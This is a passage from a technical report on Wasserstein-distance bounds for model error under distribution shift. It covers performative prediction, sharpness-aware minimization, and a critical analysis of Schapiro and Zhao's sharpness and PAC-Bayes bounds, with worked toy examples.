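Hoffhues, Römisch and Surowiec (2020), in *On Quantitative Stability in Infinite-Dimensional Optimization under Uncertainty*, give a short proof of the same square-root rate for problems with infinitely many parameters, with a constant √2 times as large. They call this rate the best possible, but in W_1 the rate is linear whenever β is finite, as it is for the mean. Rachev and Römisch had already noted that an estimate based on gradients can give a linear rate.

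When the loss's gradient jumps, the best parameter can move in proportion to the square root of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the loss is the absolute error |θ − z| plus a penalty ½θ², and 45% of the data is at −1, 45% at 1 and 10% at 0. The best θ is then 0. If the 10% at 0 moves to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and the best θ becomes 0.1. If instead only 1% of the data starts at 0, with the rest split evenly between −1 and 1, and that 1% moves to 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.0001 and the best θ becomes 0.01. The distance is 100 times smaller than in the first case, but the change in the best θ is only 10 times smaller.

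Without strong convexity, there may be no bound on how far the best parameters move when the distribution changes slightly. Let the loss be yθ with θ between −1 and 1. If y is always 0.001, the best θ is −1, and if y is always −0.001, it is 1. The lowest loss is the same in both cases. *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* (2026) states that a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small error in "both the optimal value and the optimal decisions", but the guarantee for decisions needs a condition that rules out this case.

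### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the bound on the movement of the optimum to study models that influence the data they later see. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Let μ_θ be the domain that results from deploying the model θ. They assume that

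W_1(μ_θ, μ_θ′) ≤ κ‖θ − θ′‖

for some sensitivity κ (ε in the paper). In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants respond to a linear model with weights θ by changing the features they control by −κθ. Two models with different weights then produce domains that are shifted copies of each other. The Wasserstein distance between these domains is exactly κ times the distance between the weights on those features.

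Suppose someone repeatedly deploys a model and retrains it on the resulting data. After one round starting from models θ and θ′, the retrained models are at most (β/γ) · W_1(μ_θ, μ_θ′) apart, which is at most κβ/γ times the distance between θ and θ′. When κβ/γ is below 1, every round shrinks this distance, and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For example, suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts the mean of the data, and deploying it makes that mean 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

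The limit is called performatively stable because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A stable model need not have the lowest error. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers chosen for this report, x is 1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, and the model predicts ½ + θx. The stable θ is 0.25, with a squared error of 0.1875. The best θ is 1/3, with an error of 0.183, because a more extreme model makes the outcomes easier to predict. They prove that every stable model lies within 2L_xκ/γ of every model with the lowest error.

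They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. With the loss yθ from above, suppose that deploying θ makes every y equal to κθ. Retraining then makes θ jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small κ is, unless θ starts at exactly 0.

The condition W_1(μ_θ, μ_θ′) ≤ κ‖θ − θ′‖ also fails when people act on a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at that cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can change the outcomes of students near it. Farina and Perdomo also report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when κβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which researchers generally consider intractable.

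Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. They use a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and prove that a uniform mixture of the models it produces is nearly stable, with no condition on how the data respond. Suppose that every data point z equals 1 when θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (z − θ)². Repeated retraining makes θ alternate between 0 and 1. But a mixture that deploys θ = 0.5 half the time and θ = 0.51 the other half has an average error of 0.255, and no single θ has an error below 0.25 on the data that this mixture produces.

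### Why the argument fails for neural networks

The expected loss of a neural network is usually not strongly convex, because it has many minima and a strongly convex function has exactly one. For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v · max(0, wx), we can multiply w by a positive number a and divide v by a without changing the function, because the factors cancel.

| Weights (w, v) | Prediction at x = 1 | Distance from (1, 1) |
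|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 9.04 |
| (1000, 0.001) | 1 | 999 |

All three networks make the same predictions on every input, so they have the same error on every domain, and if one is optimal, so are the others. When μ = ν, the inequality ‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W_1 would require the distance between optimal weights to be 0, but here that distance can be as large as we like. The term L_θ · ‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ then grows without limit, although the error doesn't change. The same rescaling works in larger ReLU networks, where we can multiply the weights and biases of one layer by a and divide the next layer's weights by a.

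A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in the function. Changing v from 0.001 to 0 while w stays at 1000 moves the weights by only 0.001 but makes every prediction 0. So the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant over all weights, even if we cap the loss at 1. Schapiro and Zhao assume such a constant exists, which can be true if we limit the size of the weights. In this network, if the weight vector has length at most B and the inputs are at most 1 in size, the prediction changes by at most B per unit of movement in the weights.

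### Comparing predictions instead of parameters

We can replace the distance between weights with the distance between predictions. On a fixed domain, the labels are the same for both models. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the prediction, then

|E_ν(θ_ν) − E_ν(θ_μ)| ≤ L · (average of |f_θν(x) − f_θμ(x)| over inputs x from ν).

The average disagreement between the two models' predictions replaces the parameter term when the data step comes first. Rescaling layers without changing the predictions doesn't affect it, and using it doesn't require convexity. Given both models, we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. It can still be much larger than the change in error. For example, if one model always predicts 1 too much and the other 1 too little, they have the same absolute error but disagree by 2.

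A pure covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the average label given each input, which is the best prediction under squared error. Retraining would therefore help only a model too restricted to learn that average everywhere. For example, if the label is x² and the predictor must have the form θx, the best θ is 1 when all inputs are 1 and 2 when all inputs are 2.

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) apply this idea to models that influence their own data. They measure the distance between two models as the average squared difference between the models' predictions on data from before any deployment. They require the loss to be strongly convex in the prediction, a condition that squared error meets for any network. Under further conditions, retraining converges to a model with unique predictions if the set of available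 functions is convex, and otherwise to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

In return, they need a stronger condition on how the data respond. They measure the change in the data by the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two densities. It is infinite when one distribution produces points that the other never does, so even brightening every image by 0.01 per pixel would violate the condition. They prove that W_1 can't replace the χ² divergence. Their other assumptions bound the size of the loss gradient but don't stop it from jumping between nearby inputs, so a small W_1 doesn't limit how much the average gradient changes.

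### Wasserstein distance between distributions of parameters

Some papers apply the Wasserstein distance to the parameters instead of the data. Because the training set is a random sample, the parameters learned from it also have a distribution. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues, 2021) uses this distribution to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on its domain and its average loss on its training examples. There is only one domain here, and the gap arises because the parameters depend on the examples.

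Let P be the distribution of the learned parameters, and let P_i be their distribution once we know the i-th training example. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L_θ in the parameters for every example, and there are n examples, then

|expected gap| ≤ (L_θ/n) · (sum over i of the average of W_1(P_i, P)).

If no single example affects the outcome of training much, P_i and P are close and the gap is small. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues test the bound by estimating the mean of a normal distribution with the average of n samples, using the distance |θ − z| as the loss. For 100 samples with standard deviation 1, the true expected gap is 0.00798 and the bound is 0.00799. An earlier bound based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, shrinks as 1/√n in this example, more slowly than the true gap, which shrinks as 1/n.

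This bound doesn't cover a change of domain, and W_1(μ, ν) doesn't measure the influence of the training examples. Both effects occur when a model learns from a finite sample of one domain and is then used on another. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gap between a model's weighted average loss on examples from both domains and its error on the target. Each source example contributes the mutual information between that example and the learned parameters, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two domains. That divergence is infinite when the source produces examples that the target never does, so the paper also derives bounds based on the Wasserstein distance.

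## Where does sharpness enter the bound?

The previous section bounded the effect of retraining by L_θ · ‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖, where L_θ is the steepest slope of the expected loss anywhere in parameter space. Trained models are usually near a local minimum of the loss, where the slope is much smaller. Sharpness measures how much the loss can rise near a given model, so it might give a smaller term.

### Sharpness, and how SAM lowers it

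For a radius r, the worst-case loss of θ on μ is the highest expected loss of any model whose parameters lie within distance r of θ:

E^r_μ(θ) = max over ‖β‖ ≤ r of E_μ(θ + β).

Sharpness is the rise from the model's own loss to this worst case:

S_r(θ) = E^r_μ(θ) − E_μ(θ).

Sharpness is never negative, because β = 0 is one of the choices. It depends on the domain as well as the model. In the toy example, the predictor θx has an error of |θ − 1| times the average input. The average input is 1 on μ and 2 on ν, so at θ = 0.9 and r = 0.05 the sharpness is 0.05 on μ and 0.1 on ν.

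For a smooth loss, a Taylor expansion gives the size of S_r when r is small. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that the leading term is usually r times the length of the gradient. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and the next term takes over:

S_r(θ) ≈ ½ · λ · r²,

where λ is the largest curvature, meaning the largest second derivative of the loss along any direction. With λ = 10 and r = 0.05, this is 0.0125. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow a rise of 0.05, four times as much.

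Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed to find models with a low worst-case loss. Finding the worst β exactly would cost too much, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss at θ, and move a distance r uphill along it. This is the worst direction if the loss is a straight slope.
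2. Compute the gradient at that higher point, return to θ, and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one. For example, suppose the loss is 5θ², which has curvature 10, and training starts at θ = 0.1 with r = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient is 1 at θ = 0.1 and 1.5 at the higher-loss point, θ = 0.15. SAM uses the second gradient and moves θ to 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.025, while ordinary gradient descent uses the first and moves θ to 0.05. Over further steps, ordinary gradient descent approaches 0, but SAM ends up alternating between about 0.017 and −0.017.

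With many parameters, these jumps line up with the direction of largest curvature. Wen and colleagues prove that this makes the model drift towards minima where the largest curvature is smaller. Their proof assumes that the minima form a connected surface, that r and the learning rate are small, and that every step uses all the training data. When each step uses a single example, SAM instead lowers the average curvature over all directions.

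Foret and colleagues found that the largest curvature of an image classifier's training loss on CIFAR-10 was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. At r = 0.05, their recommended default, the approximation gives a sharpness of 0.03 and 0.00125, respectively. SAM also lowered their classifiers' error, in one case from 2.2% to 1.6%, on test images from the same domain as the training images.

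### The lemma of Schapiro and Zhao

Schapiro and Zhao set out to extend the error-difference bound of Wang and colleagues to models trained with SAM. As before, L is the largest of the loss's three Lipschitz constants, for the label, the input and the parameters. For any two domains, any two models and any p ≥ 1, their Lemma 1 is

|E^r_μ(θ_μ) − E_ν(θ_ν)| ≤ S_r(θ_μ) + L · (‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ + W_p(μ, ν)),

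with the sharpness taken on μ. The proof has four steps.

1. By definition, E^r_μ(θ_μ) = E_μ(θ_μ) + S_r(θ_μ). The left side is therefore at most S_r(θ_μ) + |E_μ(θ_μ) − E_ν(θ_ν)|.
2. By the usual coupling argument, the remaining difference is at most the average absolute difference between the loss of θ_μ at (x, y) and the loss of θ_ν at (x′, y′).
3. Change the label, the input and the parameters one at a time. The difference for each pair is at most L · (|y − y′| + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖).
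4. Averaging leaves the parameter distance unchanged, and the cheapest coupling turns the other two terms into W_1 (with input and label distances added), which is at most W_p.

The published proof writes an equals sign where step 4 uses W_1 ≤ W_p, but the lemma is true either way.

Sharpness appears only in step 1, and only because the left side contains the worst-case loss. Steps 2 to 4 don't use it, and on their own they prove

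|E_μ(θ_μ) − E_ν(θ_ν)| ≤ L · (‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ + W_p(μ, ν)).

This is the two-term bound from the previous section with a single constant, so it holds for the ordinary loss without a sharpness term.

Using the lemma to bound an ordinary loss brings no gain in either direction. For an upper bound on the new model's error, the lemma gives E_ν(θ_ν) ≤ E^r_μ(θ_μ) + S_r(θ_μ) + L · (…), which counts sharpness twice because the worst-case loss E^r_μ(θ_μ) already contains S_r(θ_μ). In the other direction, it gives E_μ(θ_μ) + S_r(θ_μ) ≤ E_ν(θ_ν) + S_r(θ_μ) + L · (…), and the two sharpness terms cancel.

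If both domains use the same predictor, the parameter distance is 0 and the predictor's error changes by at most L · W_p(μ, ν). Adding a sharpness term only loosens this bound. If the domains are also equal, the lemma reduces to S_r(θ) ≤ S_r(θ).

The sharpness term is also small by assumption. Moving the parameters by at most r changes the loss by at most L_θ · r, so S_r can't exceed L_θ · r. With r = 0.05, it is at most 0.05 · L, the same amount the bound adds when all the data moves by 0.05. On Color Shifted MNIST, one of the datasets in the paper's experiments, the Wasserstein distance is 28. Sharpness therefore makes up less than 0.2% of the right side, and a perfectly flat model would have nearly the same bound as a sharp one.

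Sharpness cannot replace the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the data. Suppose the predictor is θx, the loss is absolute error, and every example in μ has input 0 and label 0. Every θ then has zero loss on μ, so the sharpness is 0 for any radius. If every example in ν has input 1 and label 0, the error rises from 0 on μ to |θ| on ν, which can be arbitrarily large.

### A bound in which sharpness does some work

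The next inequality follows from the definitions in two steps, though Schapiro and Zhao don't state it. Suppose retraining moves the parameters by at most r, so ‖θ_ν − θ_μ‖ ≤ r.

1. Apply the error-difference bound to the new model: E_ν(θ_ν) ≤ E_μ(θ_ν) + L_x · W_1(μ, ν). Here L_x is the new model's constant.
2. The new model is one of those within distance r of θ_μ, so its loss on μ is at most the worst-case loss: E_μ(θ_ν) ≤ E_μ(θ_μ) + S_r(θ_μ).

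Together they give

E_ν(θ_ν) ≤ E_μ(θ_μ) + S_r(θ_μ) + L_x · W_1(μ, ν).

This is the parameters-first split from the previous section, with sharpness in place of L_θ times the parameter distance. The first two terms on the right add up to the worst-case loss on the old domain, and SAM minimizes an approximation of it on the training sample. We can estimate both terms from labelled data from the old domain. We don't know the new model before retraining, so L_x must be a constant that holds for every model within r of the old one.

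At a minimum with curvature 10, and with L_θ = 1, the two ways of bounding the parameter step compare as follows.

| Parameters move by at most | L_θ · r | S_r ≈ ½ · 10 · r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

As long as the loss follows the parabola, sharpness is at most half of L_θ r. The slope at distance r is 10r, which can't exceed L_θ, and the loss rises by half of r times that slope. The gap shrinks when training stops before reaching a minimum, because the gradient then adds to sharpness too. With r = 0.05, a gradient of length 0.25 adds 0.0125, as much as the curvature does.

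Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every input, with loss 5(θ − y)². Every label is 0 in the old domain and 0.01 in the new one, so W_1 = 0.01. The old model has θ = 0 and no error on the old domain. Retraining on wrong labels moves θ to −0.05, and the retrained model's error on the new domain is 5 × 0.06² = 0.018. The sharpness is 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. The retrained model's loss changes by at most 0.6 per unit of change in the label, so the shift adds at most 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The bound is therefore 0.0125 + 0.006 = 0.0185.

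The inequality bounds the new model's error from above but not from below, because S_r measures the largest rise in the loss, not the largest fall. If θ_μ has the lowest loss on μ among all models within r, the lower bound needs no sharpness term: E_μ(θ_μ) ≤ E_μ(θ_ν) ≤ E_ν(θ_ν) + L_x · W_1(μ, ν).

The sharpness term is sometimes unnecessary. If retraining improves the model on ν, the old model's error bound on ν also covers the new model, as in the previous section. The term matters when retraining might make the model worse on ν, for instance because the model learns from its own mistaken predictions. Even then, once we have the new model, we can measure its loss on the old data directly, and this loss is never larger than the worst case. Sharpness is therefore useful for a guarantee made before retraining, when the new parameters are still unknown.

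Research on models that learn one task after another has for some time used the same parameter step to bound "forgetting", E_μ(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_μ), which is the rise in the loss on the first task after training on the second. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) estimates that forgetting is at most about ½ · λ · ‖θ_ν − θ_μ‖², where λ is the largest curvature of the first task's loss. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), the source of this analysis, adds that if the move from one task to the next is equally likely to go in any direction, the sum of the curvatures over all directions should track forgetting better than the largest curvature does.

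*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the estimate to models fine-tuned first on safety tasks and then on others. It concludes that curvature could explain why safety training is more easily lost when it comes first. The estimate assumes that the first model is near a minimum, which the paper checks using training losses and the size of gradient updates.

The radius is a serious restriction for large networks. In a network with a million parameters, a distance of 0.05 means a typical change of only 0.00005 per weight. If each weight moved by 0.001, the total distance would be 1. The parabola would then limit the rise in loss to 5 and the Lipschitz constant would limit it to 1, so neither limit would be informative for a loss that can't exceed 1.

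One can also measure the curvature on the new domain instead of the old one. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, do this for a pair of nearby minima, θ_μ for the training data and θ_ν for the test data. They show that

E_ν(θ_μ) ≈ E_ν(θ_ν) + ½ · sᵀHs,

where s = θ_ν − θ_μ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on ν, so that sᵀHs is the curvature along s times the squared length of s. This is an approximation to the cost of *not* retraining. It is exact for the earlier example in which the best parameter moved from 0 to 1 and the curvature was only 0.01.

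Rescaling a network without changing its function leaves sᵀHs the same, because the changes in s and H cancel. But it can change S_r a lot. For the one-unit network of the previous section, with input and label both 1 and absolute error, S_0.05 is about 0.07 at weights (1, 1) and 50 at (1000, 0.001).

When Bradley and colleagues tested their formula on the image network VGG16, it agreed well with the measured test loss, and the curvature term contributed more than the test loss at the test minimum. But H and s both depend on the new domain, so nobody can compute the term in advance. They advise lowering the curvature in every direction during training, since the direction of s is unknown. This helps only if low curvature on the training data carries over to the new data, as it did in their experiments.

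### The PAC-Bayes bound

The inequalities so far involve expected losses, but training only sees a finite sample. Schapiro and Zhao's Theorem 1 accounts for this by using a bound from Foret and colleagues, which belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds concern a model whose parameters are random. We choose one distribution P over parameters before seeing the data and another, Q, afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the average expected loss under Q exceeds the average training loss under Q by at most

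√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

where KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when Q puts its mass where P had little. Foret and colleagues turn this into a statement about one trained model θ with k parameters.

1. Let Q be Gaussian noise around θ with standard deviation σ per parameter, and let P be a wider Gaussian around 0. With a good width for P, the divergence is about ½ · k · ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/(kσ²)).
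2. Assume that adding the noise does not lower the expected loss on average. Then the expected loss of θ itself is at most the average expected loss under Q.
3. Noise with k components has length about σ√k. If σ is slightly below r/√k, the noise stays within radius r with high probability, so the average training loss under Q is at most about the worst-case training loss within r.

Writing Ê^r(θ) for that worst-case training loss, the result for losses between 0 and 1 is

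E(θ) ≤ Ê^r(θ) + √( (k · ln(1 + c‖θ‖²/r²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1) ),

where c is close to 1 when k is much larger than ln n.

The argument depends on the condition in step 2, which can fail. If θ is on top of a small bump in the expected loss, noise lowers the loss. Foret and colleagues expect the condition to hold for the final trained model but not for arbitrary parameters. Schapiro and Zhao assume it holds at a local minimum of the expected loss, but training finds a minimum of the training loss, which may be elsewhere.

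Both papers state the condition for noise whose size per parameter is set by r, but the theorem's proof needs it for noise smaller by a factor of about √k, which is 1,000 for a million parameters. The condition can hold for the larger noise and fail for the smaller noise, as it does when the parameters are on a small bump at the bottom of a wide valley in the loss.

### Theorem 1

For a model θ_μ that satisfies the noise condition on μ, Schapiro and Zhao prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

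E_μ(θ_μ) ≤ E_ν(θ_ν) + S_r(θ_μ) + C · (‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ + W_p(μ, ν)) + C · (1 + √(k ln(‖θ_μ‖²/r²) + ln(n/δ))) / √n,

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The proof chains three inequalities.

1. The PAC-Bayes bound takes the expected loss E_μ(θ_μ) to the worst-case training loss, at the cost of the term with k.
2. A standard bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss, which holds for all models in the class at once, takes the worst-case training loss to the worst-case expected loss. This adds a term of order 1/√n.
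3. Lemma 1 takes the worst-case expected loss to E_ν(θ_ν), and adds the sharpness and the two distances.

The first two steps go from the expected loss to the training sample and back, which bounds E_μ(θ_μ) by E^r_μ(θ_μ) plus the sampling terms. The sampling terms are unnecessary because E_μ(θ_μ) ≤ E^r_μ(θ_μ) holds by definition, with no noise condition and no chance of failure. The third step adds sharpness, which isn't needed to bound the ordinary loss. Steps 2 to 4 of the lemma's proof already give E_μ(θ_μ) ≤ E_ν(θ_ν) + L · (‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ + W_p(μ, ν)), which is stronger than the theorem in every respect.

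A PAC-Bayes term would be justified if the final bound contained a measurable training loss. Theorem 1 contains none, because E_ν(θ_ν) and S_r(θ_μ) are both averages over whole distributions.

The sampling term is also far too large to be informative. Take k = 1,000,000 parameters and n = 2,000 samples, and suppose the logarithm is only 1. Then

√(k · 1 / n) = √500 ≈ 22.4,

although the loss can't exceed 1. The logarithm in Theorem 1 is at least 1 whenever the weight vector is longer than about 1.65r, which is 0.08 for r = 0.05. If each weight has a size of just 0.001, the vector has length 1, the logarithm is about 6 and the term is about 55. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 6 million samples.

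If anything, these numbers favor the theorem. In Schapiro and Zhao's experiments, each domain of the Portraits dataset has 2,000 images, and the network has over 2 million connections between its three layers of 1,024 neurons alone. An intermediate line in the proof by Foret and colleagues has k/4 in place of k, which would halve the term to 11, but the bound would still be vacuous. Their proof begins by setting aside the case in which the bound exceeds 1, since the inequality is then trivially true. For a million parameters, 2,000 samples and r = 0.05, that case covers every weight vector longer than 0.0045.

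### Does the PAC-Bayes bound justify low sharpness?

A vacuous bound can still guide training if it is smaller for better models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and found that the bound guides training in the wrong direction. The PAC-Bayes argument concerns random noise, and the maximum over all perturbations enters only at step 3, where it makes the bound looser. In practice, SAM also computes a separate worst perturbation for each small group of examples, which makes the worst-case loss larger still. Judged by the bound, training with random noise should work best, followed by SAM with one perturbation for the whole training set, and SAM with groups of 128 should be worst. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, only SAM with groups of 128 substantially improved test accuracy.

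A worst-case perturbation can raise the loss far more than a random one of the same length. Wen and colleagues show that, at a minimum of the loss, a random perturbation of length r raises the loss by about ½ · r² times the *average* curvature. Suppose a model with a million parameters has curvature 10 in one direction and 0 in all others. With r = 0.05, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.0125, and a random one by about 0.00000001. They conclude that the theory behind SAM supports minimizing the average increase in loss rather than the worst-case increase.

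The worst-case radius also introduces the factor k. If P and Q have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), which depends on the length of the weight vector and not on the number of weights, k. But the noise must fit inside a ball of radius r, which forces σ down to about r/√k and makes the divergence about k‖θ‖²/(2r²). *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) avoids this by leaving σ free. Its bound adds a sharpness term that grows with σ² to a term that grows with the size of the weights divided by σ, and chooses σ to minimize the sum. For one small transformer, the sharpness coefficient is 15,524 and the measure of squared weight size is about 1,304. With the best σ, and ignoring the small contribution of δ, a bound of this form shrinks only as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

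*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) instead puts the largest curvature, λ, into the bound explicitly, under the same noise condition. With σ = r/√k, its curvature term is exactly ½ · λ · r². The sampling term is about half the size of the one above, still about 27 for a million weights of size 0.001 and 2,000 samples. In this example, a further term is about 20,000 times the largest third derivative. A smaller σ would shrink that term but make the logarithm larger.

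Other bounds for shifted domains introduce sharpness at the same point as Theorem 1. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) bounds the error on a target domain by the worst-case training loss on the source, a measure of the discrepancy between the domains, and a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/r². Sharpness enters in the step from the source sample to the source distribution, which is needed whether or not the data shift, and it does not replace any part of the discrepancy. The training method built on this bound therefore applies SAM only to the source loss.

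### Why the rate does not improve

Schapiro and Zhao acknowledge that their analysis gains little. When they chain Theorem 1 through a sequence of domains, their bound shrinks with the number of samples at the same rate as the earlier bound by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't involve sharpness. Their bound is looser for any given number of samples because it adds terms for sharpness, parameter distance and weight norm, and has a slightly worse logarithm. They describe the mismatch between this theory and the accuracy gains they measured with SAM as the main limitation of their work.

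They conjecture that a "localized" analysis could do better. The current bound covers every model in the class, including those that SAM would never find. A localized analysis would bound the change in error only for the models that SAM produces. It could also use other researchers' findings that SAM tends to learn features that vary in fewer directions, contain less noise, and draw more evenly on the useful patterns in the data.

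Such an analysis would have to show that these properties reduce the effect of the data shift itself. For an unchanged predictor, the bound is L_x · W_1(μ, ν), which depends on the model only through L_x. Features that vary in fewer directions might help, since a shift along a direction that the features ignore leaves the loss unchanged. But low sharpness alone doesn't guarantee that the loss is insensitive to inputs in this way. The predictor θx with all its training inputs at 0 is a counterexample.

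## Do flatter models lose less accuracy when the data shift?

The predictor θx, with all its training inputs at 0, shows that a flat model can be sensitive to its inputs. Flatness may help more in most neural networks, because their first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so some changes to the inputs have the same effect as a change to the weights.

### When a shift in the data is a change in the weights

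Let W be the matrix of weights in a network's first layer. (Without a subscript, W always means this matrix; W_1 and W_2 are still Wasserstein distances.) Suppose a shift replaces every input x by (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix and A is the same for all inputs. Since W(I + A)x = (W + WA)x, the network treats the shifted inputs exactly as a network with first-layer weights W + WA would treat the old ones. If every example keeps its label, the error on the new domain is the error of the perturbed model on the old domain. So if the change WA has length at most r,

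E_ν(θ) ≤ E_μ(θ) + S_r(θ).

This bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or a Wasserstein distance. In the toy example with the predictor 0.9x, shrinking every input by 5% while keeping the labels has the same effect as changing the weight to 0.855. The error rises from 0.1 to 0.145, and this increase of 0.045 equals S_r at r = 0.045.

Adding the same vector v to every input has the same effect as adding Wv to the first layer's bias (the constant the layer adds to its outputs), where W is the layer's weight matrix. The predictor θx has no bias, so its sharpness can't reflect the effect of such a shift.

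Color Shifted MNIST, which adds 1 to every pixel, is a shift of this kind. Schapiro and Zhao's image network starts with a convolutional layer, which slides 32 small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. Away from the image's edges, the shift adds to each kernel's output the sum of that kernel's weights. The largest radius they tried for SAM was 0.2, which covers this change only if the 32 sums have a root mean square of at most 0.035. For comparison, the weights of a 3 × 3 kernel with PyTorch's default random initialization typically have a sum of size 0.58. So the shift is probably a much larger weight perturbation than SAM trains against.

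### One perturbation for each example

Most shifts move different examples in different ways. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows why this matters with a small case. Three training examples all have the input 1. Two have label 1 and the other has label 0. The model gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The cross-entropy loss is lowest at θ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. We can move every input by 0.01 in two ways.

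| Shift | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|
| All three inputs move to 0.99 | 0.0000053 |
| The inputs with label 1 move to 0.99, the input with label 0 moves to 1.01 | 0.0031 |

The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 in both rows, but the loss rises nearly 600 times as much in the second. In the first row, the shift is equivalent to lowering θ to 0.686. The average loss barely changes because θ minimizes it, so the slopes of the three losses cancel. In the second row, the shift is equivalent to lowering θ to 0.686 for the examples with label 1 and raising it to 0.700 for the one with label 0. No single weight reproduces both, and the resulting changes in loss add up instead of cancelling.

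For any first layer, the smallest change to W that has the same effect as moving one input from x to x + δ is the matrix Wδxᵀ/‖x‖², which has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. Because this matrix depends on both x and δ, sharpness would have to use the worst perturbation for each example separately, then average the rises, to cover a shift of this kind. In Opazo's example, with r = 0.0069, this per-example sharpness is 0.0031, which matches the second row. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got the best results from a version of SAM that uses a separate perturbation for every 128 examples, which lies between per-example sharpness and sharpness with one perturbation shared by all examples.

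Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the link to whole networks. They prove that for every example and every input change of length at most γ, some weight change gives the same output. Its length is at most γ times the fastest rate at which the input can change the output, divided by the slowest rate at which the weights can. The weight change again differs between examples.

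Their bound on the error in a shifted domain is the sum of the training loss, the total variation distance between the domains, and a term that shrinks as the number of training samples grows. Flatness reduces only the last term. If every image is slightly brightened, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound is vacuous for a loss that can't exceed 1, however flat the model is.

### From flat minima to gentle slopes in the input

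A flat minimum can still limit how fast predictions change with the input, at least at the training examples. Let f be a network with one output, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the first layer's outputs Wx.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to the weights W is gxᵀ, and its length is ‖g‖ · ‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, and its length is at most ‖W‖ · ‖g‖. So the slope in the input is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the slope in the weights.
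2. Suppose the model fits every training example exactly, with loss ½(f − y)². The second derivative of the average loss in any one weight is then the average squared slope of f in that weight. Summed over all weights, these second derivatives give the total curvature T.
3. The root mean square slope in the input, over the training examples, is therefore at most ‖W‖√T divided by the length of the shortest input.

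With ‖W‖ = 2, T = 10 and inputs no shorter than 5, this slope, G, is at most 1.26. Suppose the gradient of f in the input changes by at most c per unit of distance. If the training set is the old domain μ, and a coupling that keeps every label moves the inputs by a root mean square distance of W_2, the average absolute error rises from 0 to at most G · W_2 + (c/2) · W_2². With c = 1, that is 0.13 for a shift of 0.1. For a shift of 10, the second term alone is 50, and no property of the minimum limits c. Flatness therefore helps with small shifts, where the first term is larger.

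*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) links input slopes to how networks are trained. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The steps diverge if ηλ exceeds 2, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 cannot settle at minima with curvature above 200. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a few examples, and the paper explains that this noise makes staying near a minimum even harder. Training can thus favour flat minima, and through them gentle input slopes, without a sharpness penalty.

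### Relative flatness

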